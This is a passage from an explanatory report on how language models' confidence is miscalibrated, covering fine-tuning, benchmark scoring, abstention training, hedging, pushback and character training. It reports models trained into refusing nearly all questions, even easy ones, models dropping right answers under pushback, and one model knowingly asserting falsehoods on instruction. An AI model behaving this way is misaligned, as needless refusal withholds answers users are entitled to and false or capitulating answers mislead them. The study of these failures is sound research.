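On a new subject, a model's average confidence may be too high or too low, depending on how many errors it makes consistently. Suppose its most consistent answers were right 75% of the time in training, so it learned to give them 75% confidence. It will be underconfident by 20 points in a subject where such answers are right 95% of the time, and overconfident by 35 points in a subject full of popular misconceptions, where they are right 40% of the time.

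Training a model's confidence to track how consistently it answers should still help when question difficulty changes, because models tend to answer easy questions more consistently, so their confidence will rise to some extent. Yax and colleagues found that confidence began to track consistency early in training and that this carried over between subjects, while confidence tracked accuracy only later and mainly on questions similar to the training ones. They tested models that answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

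### When later training changes the answers

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, which can change its confidence and its answers by different amounts. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve confidence scores on six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics. The scores came from token probabilities, agreement between samples, or both, not from confidence the models stated.

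In the study, calibration was worse after fine-tuning in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104. "Calibration" here means how well a score ranks good answers above bad ones, so these counts don't show whether average confidence was too high or too low.

After fine-tuning, token probabilities often rose on answers that got worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on a reading-comprehension set, this happened on 51% of the questions, while the opposite happened on 12%. One explanation is that fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles the training examples, even if the answer is no better.

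The study also reports that scores based on agreement between samples became relatively underconfident, meaning they fell while the answers improved. This result is doubtful. Some of the twelve scores, such as entropy, measure uncertainty and must be reversed to serve as confidence, but the published figures suggest they weren't. On one task, the change in ranking quality was +0.626 for average token probability and −0.638 for average token entropy, though the two should rank answers similarly once entropy is reversed. The agreement score behind the underconfidence result also measures variation. If it wasn't reversed, samples that came to agree more as the answers improved would count as underconfident. The same problem could have affected the split between 112 and 104.

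### Could a model's view of itself be out of date?

A model could also be underconfident because it has improved since it learned how often it is right. Suppose it learned to state 60% confidence on questions it got right 60% of the time, and later training corrected half of those errors. If its stated confidence didn't change, it would now be right 80% of the time and underconfident by 20 percentage points.

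A related hypothesis is that models learn what AI can do from text about earlier, weaker systems. A model trained on many accounts of language models failing at arithmetic might predict that it will fail too. None of the experiments described above tests either hypothesis in isolation.

Some training methods give reason to take the first idea seriously. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes filtering the remaining training questions again as the model improved, to keep them matched to its ability. A model that learned its confidence this way might succeed at roughly the same rate throughout training, even as it became much better on any fixed set of questions.

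Of the two signals that Yax and colleagues identified, knowledge of past accuracy on a topic becomes outdated when the model learns more about that topic. The other signal, consistency, should partly adjust, because a model that has learned the right answer will usually give it more consistently.

Other evidence weighs against the idea that models become underconfident because their self-estimates lag behind their abilities. Training that rewards only correctness tends to raise confidence as well as accuracy, as it did for Qwen3-8B, discussed in an earlier section, so later training may leave a model overconfident. OpenAI's agents were underconfident by 61 points on CORE-Bench, but their confidence tracked the number of error messages, which suggests a cause other than an outdated self-estimate. If text about weaker systems had a strong effect, models would probably underrate themselves more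 often than they do.

A direct test would train a model's confidence, continue training it only for accuracy, and measure the confidence gap at several points on a fixed set of questions. Developers can avoid the problem during training by updating the confidence targets as the model changes. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CORA that repeatedly groups the current model's answers by confidence and trains each group towards its current accuracy. If 15 of 20 answers given with 80–90% confidence are right, the target for all 20 is 75%. In a model with 2 billion parameters, CORA cut ECE on images from 0.060 to 0.030 with almost no change in accuracy. The updated targets still reflect the model's accuracy only on training questions.

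### Can one model be calibrated for every customer?

In September 2026, a commercial classifier called Jev brought this problem to wider attention. Jev, made by TypeSafe, chooses among outputs that the customer defines and attaches a probability to each. TypeSafe advertised these probabilities as calibrated. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no such claim can hold for every customer, because calibration depends on data that Jev has no access to.

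His example is two companies that define spam in the same way but receive different email. Suppose that among messages the model can't tell apart, 70% are spam at one company and 40% at the other. The model gives these messages the same probability of being spam at both companies, so it will be wrong by at least 15 points for one of them.

The argument is sound when the input lacks the information that distinguishes the two companies. It is weaker if a customer can add that information, for example by describing its usual email in the prompt. A model that could identify every message with certainty would also be calibrated for everyone. The title therefore overstates the case, and Molas says in the text that the calibration claim "can't hold in general".

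He also cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads. That would be a different fault, since the prompt already contained the true probability. An outside test by Wang, Jian and colleagues found much smaller errors. On 764 text questions, average confidence was 90.3% and accuracy was 85.9%, a gap of 4.4 points. The ECE was 0.045, close to the size of that gap, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence. Results on another customer's questions could differ in either direction.

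The remedy is to collect labelled cases from deployment and refit the model's confidence to them. Molas suggests Platt scaling and says a few hundred cases can be enough. If only the share of right answers has changed, as in the example at the start of this section, Platt scaling can make exactly the right correction. In that example, it leaves the slope a at 1 and sets the intercept b to 2.35.

A few hundred cases give a better estimate of a model's average accuracy than of its accuracy at extreme confidence levels. With 300 cases and 85% accuracy, the estimate of average accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. But a user who needs 99% confidence before acting has to distinguish 99% from 98%, a difference of one expected error per 100 answers.

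The labelled cases must also represent ordinary use. Companies often learn the right answer only when a customer complains or when the system sends a doubtful case to a reviewer. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but 60% of the time on the cases with labels. Refitting would make its average confidence 60% on those cases, and it could then be badly underconfident on the rest because it has again learned its confidence from unusually hard questions.

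Even a representative sample can hide differences between types of question. Wang, Jian and colleagues tested a model called Valen that was close to calibrated on images but overconfident by 9 points on text and 8 on video. Lowering its confidence enough to correct the text results would leave it underconfident by roughly 5 points on images. Correcting each type separately would avoid this, but each correction needs its own labelled cases and needs checking again when the model or its users' questions change.

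For many uses of a general chatbot, nobody has labels showing which answers were correct. A company sorting email can check whether a message was spam, but a chatbot's developer rarely finds out whether its medical or legal advice was right.

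## Which pressures from graders, users and product rules make a model sound less sure?

Calibration training is only one influence on how sure a model sounds. Companies compare versions by their test scores, users contradict the model, and training gives it a particular character. Any of these can change the model's words without changing its estimate of whether it is right. A model that says "I don't know" may be underestimating its chance of being right, or it may have a good estimate and a strict rule about when to answer.

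### Tests that reward guessing

Most test scores, and reward models that favor confident replies, encourage a model to sound more sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark each answer simply right or wrong. "I don't know" usually gets the same zero as an error, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

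Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0, penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer make answering worthwhile only above confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. A grader can then check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises.

To compare the two kinds of test, they took a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They tried this with four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, without stating any scoring rule. The published scores imply roughly these results:

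| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with method | Wrong, with method | No answer, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Only between about a fifth and a third of the answers the method withheld were right, but withholding them lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The method helps users who want an answer only if it is at least 50% likely to be right, but hurts those who would welcome a guess with a one-in-three chance.

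When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score of every model at every penalty. With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Telling the models that only right answers earn credit also had an effect by itself. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the other three models gained at most a point. Opus had been withholding some right answers. It had left about 33% of the questions unanswered, so if the gain came entirely from those, its guesses on them were right about 27% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model that answered only when at least 50% sure would also have left them unanswered. The instruction changed when Opus answered, possibly without changing its estimates of its chances of being right.

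At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. They answered too readily even when the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a method that reduces errors looks worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues infer that accuracy scores also cause models to keep guessing, by influencing how companies train and select them. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models under the two kinds of scoring. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, so even a model that follows stated penalties well still has to work out the stakes in ordinary use.

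### When training punishes errors too heavily

Kalai and colleagues point out that when scores don't match users' interests, they can favor underconfident models as well as overconfident ones. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 9 for a wrong one, but a user loses only as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. The model learns to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, while the user benefits on average from any answer more than 50% likely to be right. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the model withholds it, and the user forgoes an average gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model can do this even when it accurately estimates the chance at 80%, and asking it for a percentage might reveal that estimate.

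This example assumes that the model learns to apply the threshold to each question separately, but in practice it may learn something much cruder. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a model on problems with numerical answers, where a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer incurred a fixed penalty. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering every question would give an average score of zero at a penalty of 2.34.

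With a penalty 1.25 times as large as that, the trained model still answered 94% of the problems. With a penalty four times as large, the model abstained on at least 99% of them in each of two separate runs, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

The reward doesn't explain that last result. A penalty of about 9.4 sets the threshold at 90%, and the model probably had a better chance than that on many of the problems it had solved eight times out of eight. The paper describes a race between learning to answer accurately and learning not to answer. Under the smaller penalty, the model's accuracy when it answered passed the necessary 75% within 40 training steps, so answering still earned more on average than not answering. Under the larger one, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering. The model seems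 to have learned that answering reduced its reward on average, and to have applied this even to problems where answering would probably have increased it.

Smaller penalties can have the same effect. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that under this scheme, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. But *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that models can fall into under the same scheme. Suppose that early in training the model makes eight attempts at a question, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions score above average and training reinforces them. A right answer would have scored higher, but none of the eight attempts produced one. The model's early learning about abstaining comes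 mostly from groups of attempts like this, and it can stop answering before it discovers which questions it could get right.

The scores used to train calibration can also make a model sound less sure. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that Qwen3-4B abstained on about 3% of a set of mathematics problems before training. After training with log loss or the Brier score as the reward, it abstained on about 99%, including nearly all the easy ones. This is probably the collapse described earlier, in which a model avoids the penalty by giving up and reporting no confidence.

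### Measuring needless abstention

Early abstention training mostly used examples instead of penalties. In R-Tuning, introduced in 2023, Hanning Zhang and others fine-tuned a model to express certainty on training questions it had answered correctly and doubt on those it had answered incorrectly. In *Alignment for Honesty*, from the same year, Yuqing Yang and others trained models to say "I don't know" to questions they usually got wrong. They also measured how often a trained model declined questions it had answered correctly before training, which is a good check for needless abstention.

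A reward can discourage needless abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model refused many more of them and its accuracy on them fell sharply. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5, and the model still refused most unanswerable questions. In one test, the finished model refused about 20% of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, since a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know.

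*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. These results suggest that a model can learn to abstain and still be useful, but that this depends heavily on the size of the reward.

Recent Claude models have moved towards answering more questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test that covers 41 topics and doesn't allow web searches. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57, so it got at most 78.5% right and at most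 21.5% wrong.

Mythos 5's net score was slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error, so Mythos 5.1's extra right and wrong answers must have roughly cancelled out. If the two models have about the same knowledge, Mythos 5 was declining questions it would have answered correctly about half the time. That caution would suit a user who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, though Mythos 5.1 would be the better choice if those stakes were reversed. The comparison is not evidence that Mythos 5 was underconfident.

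Mythos 5 wasn't especially cautious compared with other models either. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the public version of Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for avoiding false answers. The second ranking is based on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer, so Fable 5 was more likely than many other models to guess when it lacked the answer.

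### Teaching a model to hedge

A hedge leaves the user with an answer, which abstention doesn't. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a method intended to change a model's hedges and nothing else. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions, and for each answer calculated the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it. They then added a phrase to match:

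| Share of other samples that agree | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | Certain |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 40–55% | Possible |

Lower shares got phrases ranging from "somewhat doubtful" to "impossible". The researchers fine-tuned three open models on the hedged answers. One version of the method put the phrase within the sentence, and the other added it at the end.

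The score measures how well the strength of each hedge matches the model's consistency. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and prompting them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.71–0.79 with hedges woven into the answer and 0.59–0.73 with hedges at the end. For the largest model, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set. The answers changed little, which is good evidence that training can change how sure a model sounds while mostly preserving its underlying preferences among answers.

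The method could still add doubt to answers that a model is nearly sure of. Suppose 95% of a model's samples give the same answer, so the right phrase is "certain". The chance that all nine other samples match that answer is 0.95⁹, or 63%. In the other 37% of cases, at most eight of the nine (89%) match, and the training example gets "very likely" or a weaker phrase. Chance can't make the phrase too strong, because nothing is stronger than "certain".

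A model that faithfully reproduced those examples would hedge such answers more than a third of the time. This follows from the design and isn't a measured result. Using more samples per question or having the model always choose its most probable phrase would reduce the problem.

In one published example, the researchers asked who directed *Anything Else*. The original model correctly named Woody Allen without hedging. After training, its main answer was that Allen was "very likely" the director, although it gave his name as certain in another sample.

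A single hedge like this isn't evidence of underconfidence. The score that Eikema and colleagues used can't detect underconfidence either, because it compares hedges with the model's consistency and doesn't measure accuracy or the direction of the error.

### Does contradiction make models doubt too much?

Models often abandon right answers when someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether the models' confidence also falls too far. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, corrected by temperature scaling. They then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model and asked for a final answer.

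The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. The advice could agree with the first answer, disagree with it or be blank. Gemma's first answer stayed visible in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the other half. There was no real adviser, so they could try all 36 combinations on each of 2,000 questions.

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of doubt. If the model's first confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its new confidence in the first answer should be

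p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

For example, a model that is 80% confident should lower its confidence to 63% if an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. It should change its answer only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table shows how far, on average, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from this standard.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
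|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time when the advice opposed it. Advice that is right 50% of the time carries no information on a question with two options, but Gemma still followed it more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. To keep its answer against advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, it needed initial confidence of 92% and 96%, when 60% and 70% would have been enough under Bayes' rule.

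When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed that answer in only 39% of the cases with opposing advice and ended up slightly overconfident. It still reacted to disagreement about twice as strongly as it should have, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more than enough to offset this. A chatbot can normally see what it has already said, so this experiment doesn't show that ordinary contradiction leaves models underconfident. Underconfidence is more likely in software that gives a model a question and a critic's objection but not the model's earlier answer.

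The figures also compare confidence with what an ideal update would produce, not with how often the answers were right. The adviser was another model whose accuracy was known, whereas the accuracy of a user who objects is rarely known.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o behaved similarly. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck more often to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't read its probabilities. In the 2026 journal version, Kumaran and colleagues report that both effects extend from simple factual questions to reasoning tasks.

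Later studies agree that pressure changes models' answers but disagree about its effect on confidence. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters switched from right answers to wrong ones 42% and 43% of the time after pushback, but from wrong answers to right ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time. Whether they gave way therefore had little to do with whether they were wrong.

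A model's stated confidence sometimes falls before it changes its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that eventually changed their answers started with an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5, which declined with each round of persuasion. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), the confidence of models that changed their answers fell further when their peers were unanimous than when the peers were divided, whether the unanimous peers were right or wrong.

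Other models change their answers without sounding much less sure. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that interpret images, and no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 under any kind of pressure, even when many answers changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence went from 0.982 to 0.978 in one condition. In the debates in *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models that defended their answers against criticism didn't lower their confidence either.

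Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) took several measures from the same conversations. With Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose. The probability of the answer's tokens often went up on the same turns. A third measure, the probability the model assigned to its answer being true when asked directly, hardly changed unless the user proposed a plausible wrong answer.

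A user who saw only the stated number would have thought the model was losing confidence, when it was mostly reacting to the length of the conversation. Tran found this mainly in that one model, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a drop in stated confidence as proof that a model's underlying estimate has fallen.

### How a model's character affects its answers

Companies also give their assistants a personality, often by training them on examples of how the character speaks. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this training can affect whether a model answers factual questions. They trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version learned reactions written as if the speaker believed they were incapable, and another learned reactions to the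 same events written as if the speaker believed they were capable. The examples contained no factual questions.

The researchers then offered both versions "I don't know" as an option on factual questions. The incapable version chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often in all five sets of models they tested. Without that option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right. On questions both could answer correctly, the incapable version said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. It was also more likely to stop trying after being told an answer was wrong.

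This is strong evidence that character training can make a model withhold answers it knows. But the experiment compares two opposite characters, so it doesn't show how much either differed from an ordinary assistant. Part of the difference could come from the capable version answering too readily. Training one of the models, Gemma-4-E4B, on other negative beliefs about itself also made it abstain considerably more often, which suggests that a generally gloomy character was part of the cause.

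It is less clear whether the incapable models had lower estimates of their chances or had just learned to speak like someone who gives up. Their knowledge was intact, but Wu and colleagues found that a separate measure of confidence changed with negative and positive characters in general, so the estimates may have changed too.

A company wouldn't need to retrain a model to get this effect. Describing the belief in the prompt reproduced the changes in behavior in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were competence-related tasks given to Qwen3-8B, where only fine-tuning worked. Instructing a model to play a modest, self-deprecating assistant could plausibly make some models say "I don't know" more often, though the study didn't test commercial products.

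Instructions can also lead a model to say the opposite of what it believes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert falsehoods, such as a claim that the moon landing was faked. In its private reasoning, the model recognized that the claim was false, but it made the claim anyway because it judged the harm to be low. This is false confidence rather than underconfidence, but it shows that the tone of a reply can be a poor guide to what a model has concluded.

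### Uncertainty about its own experience

Claude models often express doubt when asked whether they have feelings or experiences. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives examples such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". The model also raised the subject without prompting, including in open-ended conversations with itself.

Anthropic looked for the source of these expressions of doubt using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. The method often pointed to data about Claude's character, particularly data about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic didn't find this very surprising, because Claude's constitution, which it uses in training, describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. The method also pointed to other material, including examples of models explaining what they can do.

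This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment. Influence functions give only estimates, and Anthropic didn't report training a second model without the character data to see whether the doubt disappeared. We can reasonably conclude that the data contributed, but not that it was the only cause. A model could also learn this kind of doubt from the many texts about whether machines can be conscious.

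Anthropic considers some of the hedging appropriate, since the model probably can't observe its own workings reliably. But Anthropic says Mythos Preview's attraction to the topic appears "excessive" and sometimes "overly performative", and would like to avoid directly training the model to make such statements.

None of this can count as underconfidence, because nobody knows whether Claude has experiences. If Claude said there was a 20% chance that it was conscious, no existing test could show that the figure should have been 2% or 80%.

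People can judge whether a model hedges too much about its own consciousness by counting how often it raises the subject unasked or repeats a disclaimer, and by checking whether its doubt stays consistent. Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems, conducted 259 interviews with two earlier snapshots of Mythos Preview. The model expressed uncertainty when asked whether it was conscious, but usually gave a qualified yes when pressed for a more definite answer.
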